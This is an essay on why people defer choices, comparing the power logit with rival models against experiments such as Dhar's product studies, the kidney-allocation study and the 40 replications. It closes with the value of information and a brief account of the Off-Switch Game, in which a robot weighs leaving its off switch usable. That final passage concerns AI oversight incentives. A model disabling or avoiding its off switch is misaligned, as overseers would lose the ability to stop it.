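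The two formulas are easy to tell apart in data on pairs. In the dual logit, deferral is at least twice the square root of the product of the two choice probabilities. In the power logit with $p=2$, it is exactly that amount. In the trade-off case, actual deferral is 68%, above the minimum of 2 × √(0.16 × 0.16), or 32%. Deferral below the minimum would refute both formulas.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with closeness

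*Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) has a separate model for each of three reasons for deferring. The models contain no probabilities, and in each one the chooser either takes a most preferred option or takes nothing. They differ in how deferral changes as the menu grows or shrinks.

In one formula, the chooser defers when even the best option falls below a fixed standard. Someone who rejects a whole menu under this rule must also reject every smaller menu made from it. Adding an option or improving both options can end deferral but never start it.

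In one formula, the chooser defers when the menu exceeds some level of complexity, such as a number of items. Gerasimou quotes a former shoe salesman whose employer told him never to show customers more than three pairs, or they would not be able to decide on any. Under this formula, adding an option can start deferral but never end it, and the quality of the options makes no difference. Gerasimou acknowledges that this conflicts with evidence that an outstanding option can get people choosing again.

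A chooser with incomplete preferences cannot rank some options against each other, and takes an option only if it is at least as good as every other on the menu. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. The chooser starts to defer when the menu gains an option they cannot rank against their favourite, and stops when it gains one that is better than all the others. Improving both encyclopedias in the same way does not stop the chooser from deferring, because they still can't rank them.

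In the simplest limited-attention model, a person notices each option with some probability and takes the best one noticed, so they choose nothing only when they notice nothing. If they notice each option 70% of the time, they choose nothing 30% of the time with one option on the menu, 9% with two, and 2.7% with three. As Gerasimou points out, such models predict less deferral as menus grow. Improving the options doesn't change how often people defer unless better options also attract more attention.

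### Running out of time

Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, model deferral as running out of time to deliberate. A person considers one attribute at a time, such as how exciting a film is, and each option gains support according to how much of that attribute it has. Support fades over time, and each option slightly reduces the others' support. The person chooses the first option whose support reaches a threshold, or defers if none reaches it before the time limit. Bhatia and Mullett base the time limit on an idea from Jessup and colleagues (2009) and add it to an existing model of how attention moves between attributes.

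They simulated choices between options with two equally important attributes:

| Options | Description | Deferral |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) and (3, 7) | equally good | 85% |
| (3.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 3.5) | both half as good | 100% |
| (10.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 10.5) | both 50% better | 0% |
| (7.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 6.5) | same total as (7, 3) and (3, 7), but unequal | 77% |
| (7, 3) and (2.5, 6.5) | one slightly worse overall, with a trade-off | 92% |
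| (7, 3) and (6.5, 2.5) | one slightly worse on both attributes | 82% |

Better options gain support faster, so improving both options reduces deferral sharply. The exact rates mean little because they depend on the time limit. Extending it from 10 steps to 12 lowers the last two rates in the table to 56% and 45%.

Those two rows have the same total values, but the model predicts less deferral when one option is worse on both attributes. The options (7, 3) and (6.5, 2.5) are both strong on the first attribute, which draws attention to that attribute and speeds up the better option. The power logit predicts the same deferral for both rows if an option's total value determines its stimulus intensity.

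Worsening one option can also reduce deferral. When Bhatia and Mullett made (3, 7) a tenth as good, deferral fell from 85% to 81%, because a weak option suppresses its competitor less. Without suppression, and with attention no longer drawn to shared attributes, the same change raised deferral from 71% to 77%, because only one option then had a real chance of reaching the threshold. Adding an option can likewise raise or lower deferral, because the new option may be chosen or may only slow the others.

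To test the idea, Bhatia and Mullett asked 58 people to rate 100 popular films and then choose between pairs of them. Each person saw the same 100 pairs twice, once with a forced choice and once with a key to press if they could not decide. They pressed the key 23% of the time. When forced to choose, people took an average of 2.58 seconds on the pairs they deferred on when they had the option, and 1.87 seconds on the other pairs. When free to defer, they took 1.52 seconds to choose a film and 1.73 seconds to defer.

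These times fit a limit that cuts off slow decisions. A model with such a limit described 68% of the 49 people analysed better than one in which deferral was unrelated to time. That comparison is a weak test, however, and most theories of conflict also predict that hard choices will be slow. The limit need not be deliberate. Bhatia and Mullett note that the mathematics is the same if people get distracted at a random moment.

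The film ratings are more informative about the power logit. People deferred less when the two ratings were further apart, as the power logit predicts, but also when the average rating was higher. If intensity is an exponential function of the rating, as the derivation from two noisy rounds suggests, only the difference between the ratings should affect deferral. The effect of the average is then evidence against the power logit, unless the better-rated pairs also had wider gaps.

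The predictions compare as follows:

| Explanation | Adding an option | Improving both options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing good enough | less deferral or no change | less deferral or no change |
| Limited attention | less deferral | no change, unless better options attract attention |
| Too many options | more deferral or no change | no change |
| Incomplete preferences | either direction | no change if the trade-off remains |
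| Running out of time | either direction | less deferral |
| Power logit | either direction | no change if both improve in proportion |
| Reciprocal differences | either direction | less deferral |

The usual experiment adds an option, but this is a poor test of the near-tie explanation. A rise in deferral, like the one among Ontario doctors offered a second drug, is evidence against the low-quality and limited-attention explanations, but every other explanation in the table is consistent with it.

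### Equally good, or not comparable

Philosophers have a test for whether a hard choice is a tie. Suppose someone has a job offer in Lisbon and another in Oslo and can't say that either is better. The Lisbon employer then adds €200 a year. The person prefers the improved Lisbon offer to the original one. If the original offers had been equally good, the improved Lisbon offer would be better than the Oslo offer. If the person still can't say which is better, the original offers were not equally good.

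This is the small-improvement test. A slight bonus settles a tie, but it does not settle a case of incomparability, in which there is no fact about how the options compare. It also does not settle what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity, which she argues is a fourth way for options to compare, beside "better", "worse" and "equally good". The test therefore cannot separate parity from incomparability. It also cannot rule out ignorance, since one job may be better without the person knowing which, and €200 may be too little to outweigh the doubt.

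A near tie can look like incomparability if Oslo was slightly ahead and the bonus only brought Lisbon level. The remedy is to run a second comparison with the bonus added to Oslo instead. If the offers were nearly equal and the bonus is large enough to notice, the person should prefer the improved job in at least one of the two comparisons. If they prefer it in neither, a near tie doesn't explain their answers.

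The test also exposes a weakness in any model that gives each option a single value. If Lisbon and Oslo have the same value, such a model treats comparing the improved Lisbon offer with Oslo the same as comparing it with the original Lisbon offer. But people find the second comparison easy. With intensities of 10.1 and 10, the power logit with $p=2$ predicts almost 50% deferral in both cases, so a person would defer about half the time when choosing between a job and the same job with better pay. A model with incomplete preferences avoids this problem because it can rank the two Lisbon offers without ranking either against Oslo.

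People with incomplete preferences have a reason to defer. Someone who swaps freely between options they can't rank might trade the improved Lisbon offer for Oslo, then Oslo for the original Lisbon offer, and end up €200 worse off. Gerasimou notes that a person who takes only a most preferred option is safe from this kind of loss. That person's choices also show whether they are indifferent or indecisive between two options. If they are indifferent and willing to take one, they are always willing to take the other. If they are indecisive, they never take either when both are on the menu.

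Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the difference between conflict and indifference with a runaway trolley. People asked whether it should spare a thousand people or their own mother may have strong reasons on both sides, which is conflict. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, they have hardly any reason to spare either, which is indifference. A model that keeps only the difference between two total scores can put both cases at zero, though a trivial reason would be enough to settle the second.

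### Who gets the kidney?

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues compared several causes of indecision on the same data. They asked people online which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney, and gave each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. The patient who didn't receive it was likely to die within a year.

In McElfresh and colleagues' first study, 62 people answered 15 questions with the option to flip a coin, and another 60 had to pick a patient. (The appendix gives 60 and 59, but the vote totals match the larger numbers.) The first group chose the coin 30% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether people did so only because the patients seemed equal. If so, splitting the coin answers evenly between the patients should reproduce the forced choices. After such a split, the more popular patients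 had 77% of the votes, compared with 83% under forced choice.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin answers would have gone to the more popular patient under forced choice. Many people who asked for the coin were therefore leaning one way. This rules out exact indifference as the general explanation, but not a near tie, where people would be expected to lean slightly. The statistical test also treated each person's 15 answers as if they came from different people, which overstates the certainty of the result.

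One question is harder to reconcile with closeness. When forced to choose, 54 of 60 people picked the same patient, but 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin did so. With forced-choice shares of 90% and 10%, the power logit with $p=2$ predicts 18% deferral, not 56%. Raising $p$ to about 8 would match the 56%, but the formula would then predict that almost nobody picks the less popular patient, and five of the 62 did. Because these are group figures, differences between people could account for part of the mismatch.

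The second study tested five formulas. Each gives a score to picking patient $i$ ($S_1$), picking patient $j$ ($S_2$, which is $S_1$ with the patients swapped) and flipping the coin ($S_0$). With the usual random noise, the probability of the coin is

$$\frac{e^{S_0}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

The table shows each formula and how often it predicts the coin when $\lambda=1$ and the two patients have the utilities in the column headings.

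| Cause of indecision | $S_1$ | $S_0$ | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $\lambda$ | 58% | 58% | 27% |
| Large difference | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $2\lvert u(i)-u(j)\rvert-\lambda$ | 16% | 16% | 73% |
| Both unattractive | $u(i)$ | $\lambda$ | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| Both attractive | $u(i)$ | $2\min\{u(i),u(j)\}-\lambda$ | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| No dominance | $\min_n\,(u_n(i)-u_n(j))$ | $\lambda$ | – | – | – |

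The "no dominance" formula compares the patients on each feature $n$ separately and uses the feature on which patient $i$ compares worst. Under this formula, a person tends to flip the coin unless one patient is better by a large enough margin on every feature, for example by being younger, drinking less and having more children.

The "both unattractive" formula is the fixed-threshold model, with $e^{u}$ as the value of each patient and $e^{\lambda}$ as the value of the outside option. The "small difference" formula includes the power logit with $p=2$ as a special case for pairs. The two give identical probabilities when $\lambda$ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and the stimulus intensities are $e^{u}$. The small-improvement test shows why small differences are not the same as Chang's parity, although McElfresh and colleagues connect the two.

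This study again had one group with the coin and one without. Each group had 132 people, and each person answered 40 randomly generated comparisons. In the group with the coin, McElfresh and colleagues set aside the 26 people who never chose it. For each of the other 106, they fitted every formula to 20 answers and checked it on the remaining 20. They added three general-purpose models for comparison.

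| Best-fitting model | Share of the 106 people |
|---|---|
| Small difference | 27% |
| Both attractive | 21% |
| Large difference | 10% |
| Both unattractive | 8% |
| No dominance | 0% |
| Neural network | 28% |
| Standard logit | 5% |
| Random answers | 1% |

(The paper's text says that this ranking used the fitted answers, but its table says the held-out ones. The latter is more plausible, because the neural network fitted the first 20 answers almost perfectly and would otherwise have won nearly everywhere.)

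Small differences were the most common of the five causes, but they best explained the answers of only about a quarter of the people who were ever indecisive. The fixed-threshold model did much worse. The shares are not a reliable count of types of people, though, because the formulas were close in accuracy. For the median person, "small difference" gave the held-out answers a typical probability of about 43%, against 44% for "both attractive", 41% for "large difference" and 33% for guessing. With only 20 answers to check, one or two could change which formula fit a person best.

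Among people who had to pick a patient, the "both attractive" formula was the best fit for only 1%, compared with 20% for "small difference" and 23% for "large difference". McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some people may worry about turning away a deserving patient only when they can leave the decision to a coin, or that the researchers' own assumptions about forced choices may be wrong. They were also surprised that "large difference" did so well, since it implies that people are indecisive when one patient is clearly preferable.

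Flanigan and Si describe their notion of conflict as a hybrid of "both attractive" and "small difference", which together were the best fit for 48% of the indecisive group. This notion would suit a choice between two patients who both have a strong claim. Improving both options may therefore have opposite effects in different settings. Better films made people more willing to choose, perhaps because they would enjoy either one, but when both patients are more deserving, turning one away may be more painful.

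Flipping a coin is not quite deferral, because it settles who gets the kidney without waiting or leaving the decision to someone else. People may also want the coin because it is fair, even if they can easily compare the patients. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did. They could see which patient drank less, but may have thought one extra drink a week was a poor reason to let someone die.

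## What experiments on people have found

Most of the evidence that conflict causes deferral comes from experiments that show different menus to different groups of people. The best-known ones are in Tversky and Shafir's *Choice under Conflict*, and *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) gives the questions and percentages. In one, students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99 or wait until they had learned more, and 34% waited. In a second group, who could also buy a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, 46% waited and the rest split evenly between the two players. In a third group, whose second option was instead an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, 24% waited.

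Shoppers who see two bargains in one shop may reasonably wait in case there are more. To rule out this explanation, Tversky and Shafir ran another experiment with real prizes and nothing to gain by waiting. They paid 80 students $1.50 to fill in a questionnaire, then offered to swap the money for a prize worth a little over $2. When the only prize was a metal pen, 25% kept the money. When students could choose either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, 53% kept the money.

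The 12-point rise for the CD players is weak evidence on its own. With 121 students in one group and 124 in the other, a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.054, slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nineteen. The difference between the two pairs of players, 46% against 24%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

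In a different experiment, students looked through 12 gambles and then received two of them. They could pick one or pay $1 to add another, drawn at random from the list. Some got a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35. Others got a 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14, so the first gamble was clearly better. Tversky and Shafir asked similar questions about student apartments. On average, people asked for another option 64% of the time when the pair involved a trade-off and 40% of the time when one option was better.

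### Hard trade-offs or close values?

The gambles show how a trade-off differs from a near tie. The average winnings are $9.75 and $10.50 in the pair with a trade-off, and $9.75 and $9.10 in the pair without one. The gaps are almost the same size, so a power logit with average winnings as the stimulus intensity predicts almost the same deferral for both pairs (just under 50% with $p=2$). If the gambles followed the overall pattern of 64% deferral with a trade-off and 40% without, the difference was due to the trade-off rather than the size of the gap.

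Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, reached the opposite conclusion. In the first of seven studies, 190 marketing students decided whether to buy products such as a laptop or an electric shaver. They could also collect more information or look for other brands, and both count as deferral. Some students saw one model. Others saw it beside a second model that a separate group had rated either about as attractive or clearly less attractive. A second study with 300 students used a similar design, and its results appear here with those for the CD players:

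| Experiment | One option | Two attractive options | One option clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD players | 34% | 46% | 24% |
| 190 students, average of four products | 41% | 52% | 28% |
| 300 students, average of four products | 36% | 47% | 18% |

Dhar's equally attractive models differed on either two features or four. More differences mean more trade-offs, but deferral was about the same, at 53% with two and 51% with four. In the 300-student study, Dhar instead varied the size of the differences, which also had no clear effect. These students had already looked through all five models on sale, so they learned nothing new from the menu about what else they might find.

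Dhar then kept the options the same and changed what people did before or during the choice. When students first rated how much each feature attracted them or put them off, deferral rose from 38% to 55%. Their ratings of the two options' attractiveness moved closer together, but their ratings of the options' similarity did not change. This is probably the paper's cleanest evidence that closeness in value matters, because both groups saw the same products.

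Another group of students could take both options. Deferral was 27% with one option, 45% when students had to pick one of two, and 23% when they could take both. Being allowed to take both would not have helped people who found neither option good enough. Dhar tried to avoid pairs that are better together, but one problem offered a film and dinner on a Friday night, and 66% took both.

Practice at making trade-offs also reduced deferral. Some students first stated how much they would pay for improvements in a product's features, such as an extra outgoing message on an answering machine. When two options were close, these students deferred 30% of the time, compared with 45% for students who had not practised. When one option was clearly better, practice lowered deferral only from 19% to 16%, although there was less room for it to fall.

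Dhar's explanation is that people are unsure how much they value each feature, so a slight preference might reverse if they thought again, and that practice makes them surer. On this account, deferral depends on how large the gap in value is compared with the chooser's uncertainty about it. A small gap needn't cause deferral when there is nothing to be unsure about, as in a choice between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar. The power logit could represent practice as a lower $p$ or as a wider ratio between the intensities, but the model doesn't determine which.

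In a smaller study, 30 students thought aloud while making six choices each. They deferred 44% of the time when the options were close and 22% of the time when one was clearly better. Those who deferred between close options voiced an average of 2.6 thoughts in favour of one option and 2.4 in favour of the other, while those who chose voiced 2.6 and 1.4.

The statistics in this study look more certain than they should. Dhar's test result is about what 180 separate people would produce, so it apparently ignores that each student answered six times. The first two studies also have a problem, because Dhar identified close options by their average ratings. Two models can get the same average because everyone finds them equally good, or because half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other. Individual students would face a near tie only in the first case.

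### The trouble with a single option

The power logit fits the two pairs of CD players surprisingly well. In the group offered the better Aiwa, 27% bought the Sony, 27% bought the Aiwa and 46% waited, which fits an exponent of about 1.89. In the group offered the inferior Aiwa, 73% bought the Sony, 3% bought the Aiwa and 24% waited, which fits an exponent of about 1.88. Root additivity requires the two exponents to be equal, and they almost are. But only two people bought the inferior Aiwa. If one had waited instead, the second exponent would be about 2.1, and if one more person had bought it instead of waiting, it would be about 1.7.

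The group offered only one player is a bigger problem. The power logit predicts that everyone buys a lone option, but between 34% and 41% of people in the table did not. Adding a group of people who would never buy anything, as with the Ontario doctors, does not explain this. Those people would still decline after the shop added an inferior model, yet deferral then fell well below the rate for a single option.

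Shafir and colleagues explain the fall in deferral by saying that the inferior model gives people a reason to buy the better one. Sales of the better model also rose, which the power logit does not allow. In Dhar's study of 300 students, 65% bought the better model when it was offered alone and 74% when it was offered beside an inferior one.

These were imaginary purchases, but people also put off choosing real goods. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2014), in *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, whose co-authors include Gerasimou, offered people menus of two to five headsets with similar prices. Of the 154 people who were free to defer, 35% did so at least once, and those who did deferred on almost half the menus. In the second of two experiments, deferring cost 50 pence and gave people no new information. (They paid only if they were among the quarter who won a headset and that menu came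 up in a draw, so the average cost was about half a penny.)

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that people who could defer chose more consistently. The share who contradicted their own earlier choices was 14 percentage points higher among people who had to choose every time. This fits the idea that people sometimes defer when they would otherwise choose arbitrarily.

The researchers' first experiment included menus with a single headset, where deferring cost £1 and made no sense. They excluded 58 people who deferred on such menus, which left 86 in the part of the experiment that allowed deferral. Some of the 58 may have misunderstood the task, and others may have wanted to show that they disliked the headset. Excluding them is defensible in a study of consistency, but the remaining data cannot be used to test whether people always accept a lone option.

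### Forty replications

In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reexamined the published data and ran 40 replications with a total of 26,703 participants. Some replications were close to the original experiments, and others tested the same ideas in new ways. Simonson was unlikely to be hostile to the earlier work, since he had co-written *Reason-based choice* and co-chaired Dhar's dissertation.

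Evangelidis and colleagues tested whether people defer more when two options involve a trade-off than when there is only one option, or when one of the two dominates the other (is better with no offsetting drawback). They also compared hard trade-offs with easy ones, following a 1998 study by the consumer researcher M. F. Luce. They conclude that their results "cast doubt on the replicability of prior research", and that more work is needed to reveal a robust link between deferral and experimental manipulations of conflict.

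The replications averaged about 670 people each. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would detect a rise from 34% to 46% nearly 90% of the time, so the CD-player effect should have been easy to find if it were real and typical. Evangelidis and colleagues also cite the main papers on the p-curve, a method for evaluating a body of research by the distribution of its significant p-values. A real effect studied with enough people produces many very small p-values, while a cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers selectively reported their results.

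This conclusion is about the effect's reliability. Conflict may still cause deferral for some products and some people, but if nobody can say in advance which ones, the effect is little use for predicting what a shopper or a patient will do. The trial of American doctors by Altinger and colleagues, in which a second drug made them more likely to prescribe, also suggests that the effect is unreliable. Gerasimou, in the version of 2 December 2026, still calls it "a well-established fact" that people often opt out when they find options hard to compare. That overstates the evidence from experiments that add a second option.

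The replications mainly concern trade-offs. They count directly against the claim that a second attractive option reliably makes people defer, which the power logit also predicts. They are less informative about near ties, because none of the three comparisons varies the gap in value while keeping the trade-offs the same.

Better evidence on near ties comes from studies in which each person makes many choices and the researchers estimate closeness from that person's own answers. In Bhatia and Mullett's film study, people deferred less when their ratings of the two films were further apart. McElfresh and colleagues compared formulas for five causes of indecision about kidneys, and the "small difference" formula was most often the best fit. These studies avoid the problem of average ratings, but the researchers did not assign the film ratings at random. People may give middling ratings to films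 they barely remember, so when two films have similar ratings, people could be deferring because they know too little about the films to choose.

People may still prefer one of two options after adjusting them to be equally attractive. Shafir and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment by Paul Slovic in which people filled in a missing amount to make two gift packages of cash and coupons equally attractive. When they chose between the packages a week later, 88% took the one that offered more of what they considered more important, cash or coupons. If the packages had still been equally attractive, the choices should have split about evenly.

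A 2003 paper by Dhar and Simonson made a related claim, that letting people opt out draws them mainly away from options that are average on everything or a compromise between extremes. *Brief Commentary: A Reexamination of the Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (Evangelidis, forthcoming) reports nine preregistered replications of that paper. The replications support only some of its hypotheses, and letting people opt out did not systematically draw them away from particular options.

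The power logit predicts that when people can opt out, the weaker option loses proportionally more than the stronger one. If a forced choice splits 60 to 40 and $p=2$, the split among people who still choose should be 69 to 31. The replications concerned average and compromise options, not weaker ones, so they do not settle whether this prediction holds.

### Value, importance and time pressure

How close the options are in value may matter less than how good they are. In *Characterizing the Causes, Dynamics, and Consequences of Choice Deferral*, Su, Leng and Shenhav asked 56 people to rate 210 products and then make 80 or 100 choices among them. For each set of products, people could choose now or later, but they knew they would eventually have to choose. Most deferred at least sometimes. People deferred more often when the products were similar in value and when their average value was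 low, and average value was the stronger predictor.

When Su and colleagues asked people to remove the product they liked least, the pattern reversed, and people put off decisions about good products. This suggests that they were judging whether the options suited the task, which is closer to applying a threshold than to responding to a near tie. Decision times also support this. People who were willing to defer did so faster for poor sets than for good ones, but they should have taken longer over poor sets if they deferred because time had run out. As with the film ratings, an effect of average value counts against the power logit if intensity is an exponential function of the ratings.

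People also defer decisions because the decisions are important. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven online experiments. In the first, 200 people read about a retirement plan that seemed to fit their needs. They could join it, or look at other plans on a website and decide later. When the decision would affect about 80% of their retirement income, 87% deferred, compared with 69% when it would affect 3%. In the second experiment, people could switch plans or quit at any time, so joining did not reduce their flexibility, but the difference was similar (79% and 65%).

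Krijnen and colleagues found that people were more likely to defer a decision when it was more important, even when waiting cost money and had no material benefit. The effect disappeared when one option was clearly dominant, but otherwise did not depend on how much the options conflicted. In the first two experiments, people also expected the more important decision to be more difficult, so importance and difficulty may be hard to separate in practice, even when the options stay the same.

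Multiplying every intensity by the same number doesn't change the choice probabilities in the power logit, so higher stakes would have to act through a higher $p$. Raising $p$ from 1.5 to 2 increases deferral from 29% to 50% for two equal options, but only from 1.4% to 2% when one option has 99% of the total intensity. This is consistent with the finding that importance had no effect when one option was dominant. But a higher $p$ should matter most near a tie, whereas importance otherwise had the same effect at different levels of conflict.

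Some people defer because they lack a definite reason to act. Shafir and colleagues describe an experiment in which students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those who did not yet know their result, 61% would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they did. Only about 30% of those who knew they had passed would pay to wait, and about the same share of those who knew they had failed. More than half of each of these two groups would buy the holiday at once. Only one holiday was on offer, so a near tie between holidays cannot explain the choice to wait.

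In five studies reported in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high but not when it was low. If people deferred only because they ran out of time, a shorter limit should have increased deferral. Time pressure may have led them to use a simpler rule, such as comparing the options on one feature, which can settle a choice that a full comparison leaves open.

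### Longer menus

Research on choice overload usually compares small assortments with large ones. In the best-known experiment, shoppers at a tasting stand were less likely to buy jam when the stand displayed more varieties. Collins's *Not the jam study again* describes a review by Scheibehenne and colleagues, who found that the average effect of assortment size across many studies was effectively zero. Larger assortments increased purchases in some studies and reduced them in others. An attempt to repeat the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket found no effect, and neither did experiments with chocolates and jelly beans.

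An average effect of zero is equally consistent with two explanations: the power logit, in which a longer menu can either raise or lower deferral, and assortment size having no effect, with the differences between studies being noise. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether each shopper had a clear favourite on each menu. Dhar's studies can't distinguish them because their menus never had more than two options.

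### How the power logit's predictions have fared

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People always accept a lone option | Contradicted | 34% to 41% deferred in the early experiments |
| Adding a second, comparable option increases deferral | Contested | Early experiments found it, but 40 replications cast doubt on it |
| Adding a clearly inferior second option never reduces deferral | Contradicted by the early experiments | Deferral fell by 10 to 17 points |
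| A wider gap in value reduces deferral | Supported within individuals, contested between groups | Choices among films and other products, against the replications with dominated pairs |
| Improving both options in proportion changes nothing | Contested | People deferred less when the average value was higher |
| A third option increases deferral if it is a close rival and reduces it if it is far better | Untested | Overload studies rarely measure each person's favourite |
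| Worsening one of two equal options reduces deferral more than improving it by the same amount | Untested | The result also depends on the units of value |
| One exponent fits a person's choices from every menu | Untested | The CD-player figures come from groups |

The first row partly reflects the model's deliberately narrow scope, but the second row is more damaging. If adding a second attractive option does not reliably increase deferral, explaining such an increase is weaker support for a model, and the fixed-threshold model's failure to explain it is a less serious flaw.

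The power logit's best-supported prediction is that people defer less as the gap in value between options widens. But the reciprocal-differences model and the "small difference" formula from the kidney study predict the same thing, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer the power logit to its rivals.

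## When deferring at a near tie is worth its cost

Deferring between two equally good options seems wasteful, because neither choice is worse than the other and waiting usually has some drawback. Philosophers discuss this problem through Buridan's ass, a hungry animal halfway between two identical bundles of hay. Dellsén and Sharadin (2017), in *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass*, report a consensus that the ass may rationally go to either bundle, even though it has no stronger reason to go to that one than to the other. It does have a strong reason to choose one of them, because otherwise it will starve.

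The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit calls this picking, as opposed to choosing, which requires a reason to prefer the option one takes. Someone who is allowed one sweet from a bowl of apparently identical ones, and wants one, can only pick. In the power logit with $p=2$, by contrast, the ass stays where it is half the time, which may describe how some people behave but would be bad advice.

The objection holds for the hay because the ass knows that the bundles are the same. But options can also look equal because the person choosing knows little about them. Someone with two job offers may expect to be equally happy in either job, yet be almost sure that one of them will turn out much better. Accepting either offer now risks taking the worse job, so asking around for a few more days might be worth the delay.

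### What it is worth to find out

Let $d$ be the value of the first option minus the value of the second. Suppose that the chooser's belief about $d$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so that $\mu$ is the expected gap and $\sigma$ measures how unsure the chooser is about it. Without further information, the best policy is to take whichever option $\mu$ favours. A chooser who could learn $d$ exactly would switch whenever the favourite turned out to be the worse option. On average, this is worth

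$$V=\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)-|\mu|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of that point. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, derives the formula and credits it to work by Schlaifer in 1959.

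The case of $\mu=0$ is easy to check without the formula. Someone who picks at random gets the worse option half the time. The absolute gap between the options averages about $0.80\sigma$, so picking at random loses about $0.40\sigma$ on average compared with knowing which option is better.

| Expected gap $\mu$ | Value of finding out, $\sigma=10$ | Value of finding out, $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
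| 0 | 3.99 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.98 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | almost 0 |

In both columns, information is worth most at the tie. If finding out costs 1, a chooser with $\sigma=10$ should defer for any expected gap up to about 9. A chooser with $\sigma=1$ should never defer, because even at an exact tie the information is worth less than 1. Deferring at a tie is worthwhile only if $\sigma$ is above 2.5. It therefore makes sense to defer when the options look equal because the chooser knows too little about them, but not when the chooser already knows they are about equal.

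The peak at $\mu=0$ does not depend on the bell curve. Delquié's *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* proves that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most, measured in utility, to someone indifferent between the options, and worth less the more strongly they prefer one. In the formula above, greater uncertainty (a larger $\sigma$) always makes information more valuable, but Bickel cites a 1974 result by Gould that this is not true of every distribution.

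### A model without σ

The power logit contains only the intensities and the exponent, so it gives the same prediction for two tins of the same soup as for two jobs in unfamiliar cities if the intensities in each pair are equal. But a person should pick a tin at once and may have good reason to wait before picking a job, because only the jobs are worth investigating. Whether equal values should make a choice hard is therefore a real question, not mostly one of semantics, as Gerasimou holds.

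Adding $\sigma$ to the model is hard. In the derivation from two noisy rounds, the amount of noise $s$ could stand for the chooser's uncertainty, so that $\hat u=e^{v/s}$. More noise would then increase deferral between a better and a worse option by bringing their intensities closer together. But options with the same $v$ have equal intensities at every level of noise. With $p=2$, deferral at an exact tie would be 50% however much the chooser knew about the options, so uncertainty would have no effect in the case where it matters most. Alternatively, $p$ could be close to 1 for soup and higher for jobs, but this would give up root additivity, which requires the same $p$ for every menu.

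Dhar found that practice at making trade-offs reduced deferral between close options. The value of information explains this more naturally, because practice can lower $\sigma$ without changing the expected gap.

### The delay has to teach something

The $\sigma$ in the formula is the uncertainty that the delay would remove, which may be much less than the total uncertainty. Bickel gives the example of an oil company that expects a well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and earns nothing if it does not drill. If the company is risk-neutral, knowing the well's exact value in advance would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value.

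Bickel shows that imperfect information is worth what perfect information would be worth if $\sigma$ were multiplied by the correlation. Here that reduces $\sigma$ from 20 to 10, so the survey is worth only $0.83 million, rather than half the value of perfect information (about $2 million), and the company should decide without it. If the company had expected the well to break even, the same survey would have been worth $3.99 million, almost twice its price. Weak evidence can thus be worth buying near a tie even if it would not be worth its price to someone who already clearly favors one option.

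Many deferrals in the experiments on people fail this test. The students who turned down the pens, and some of the people who paid to defer a choice of headset, stood to learn nothing new by waiting. They could still have wanted time to think, since a delay can bring information from introspection and memory as well as from outside (Strzalecki, 2023, *Sequential Evidence Accumulation*). But neither experiment gives much reason to think that people defer because they have worked out what the delay is worth.

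### Asking a human

A machine that hands a decision to a person gets information from the person's answer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use a simple case to study when a machine has an incentive to leave its off switch working. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, $U$, may be positive or negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

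If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, waiting yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and zero otherwise. The gain over the robot's own best guess is $V$. The near tie here is between acting and doing nothing, and the robot gains most from the human's judgment when it expects the action to be neither good nor bad on balance. It also gains more when it is less sure of the action's value.

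This depends on a link between the human's answer and $U$. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better for the robot than acting on its own best guess. For the same reason, a coin toss doesn't help an undecided person unless they value its fairness.

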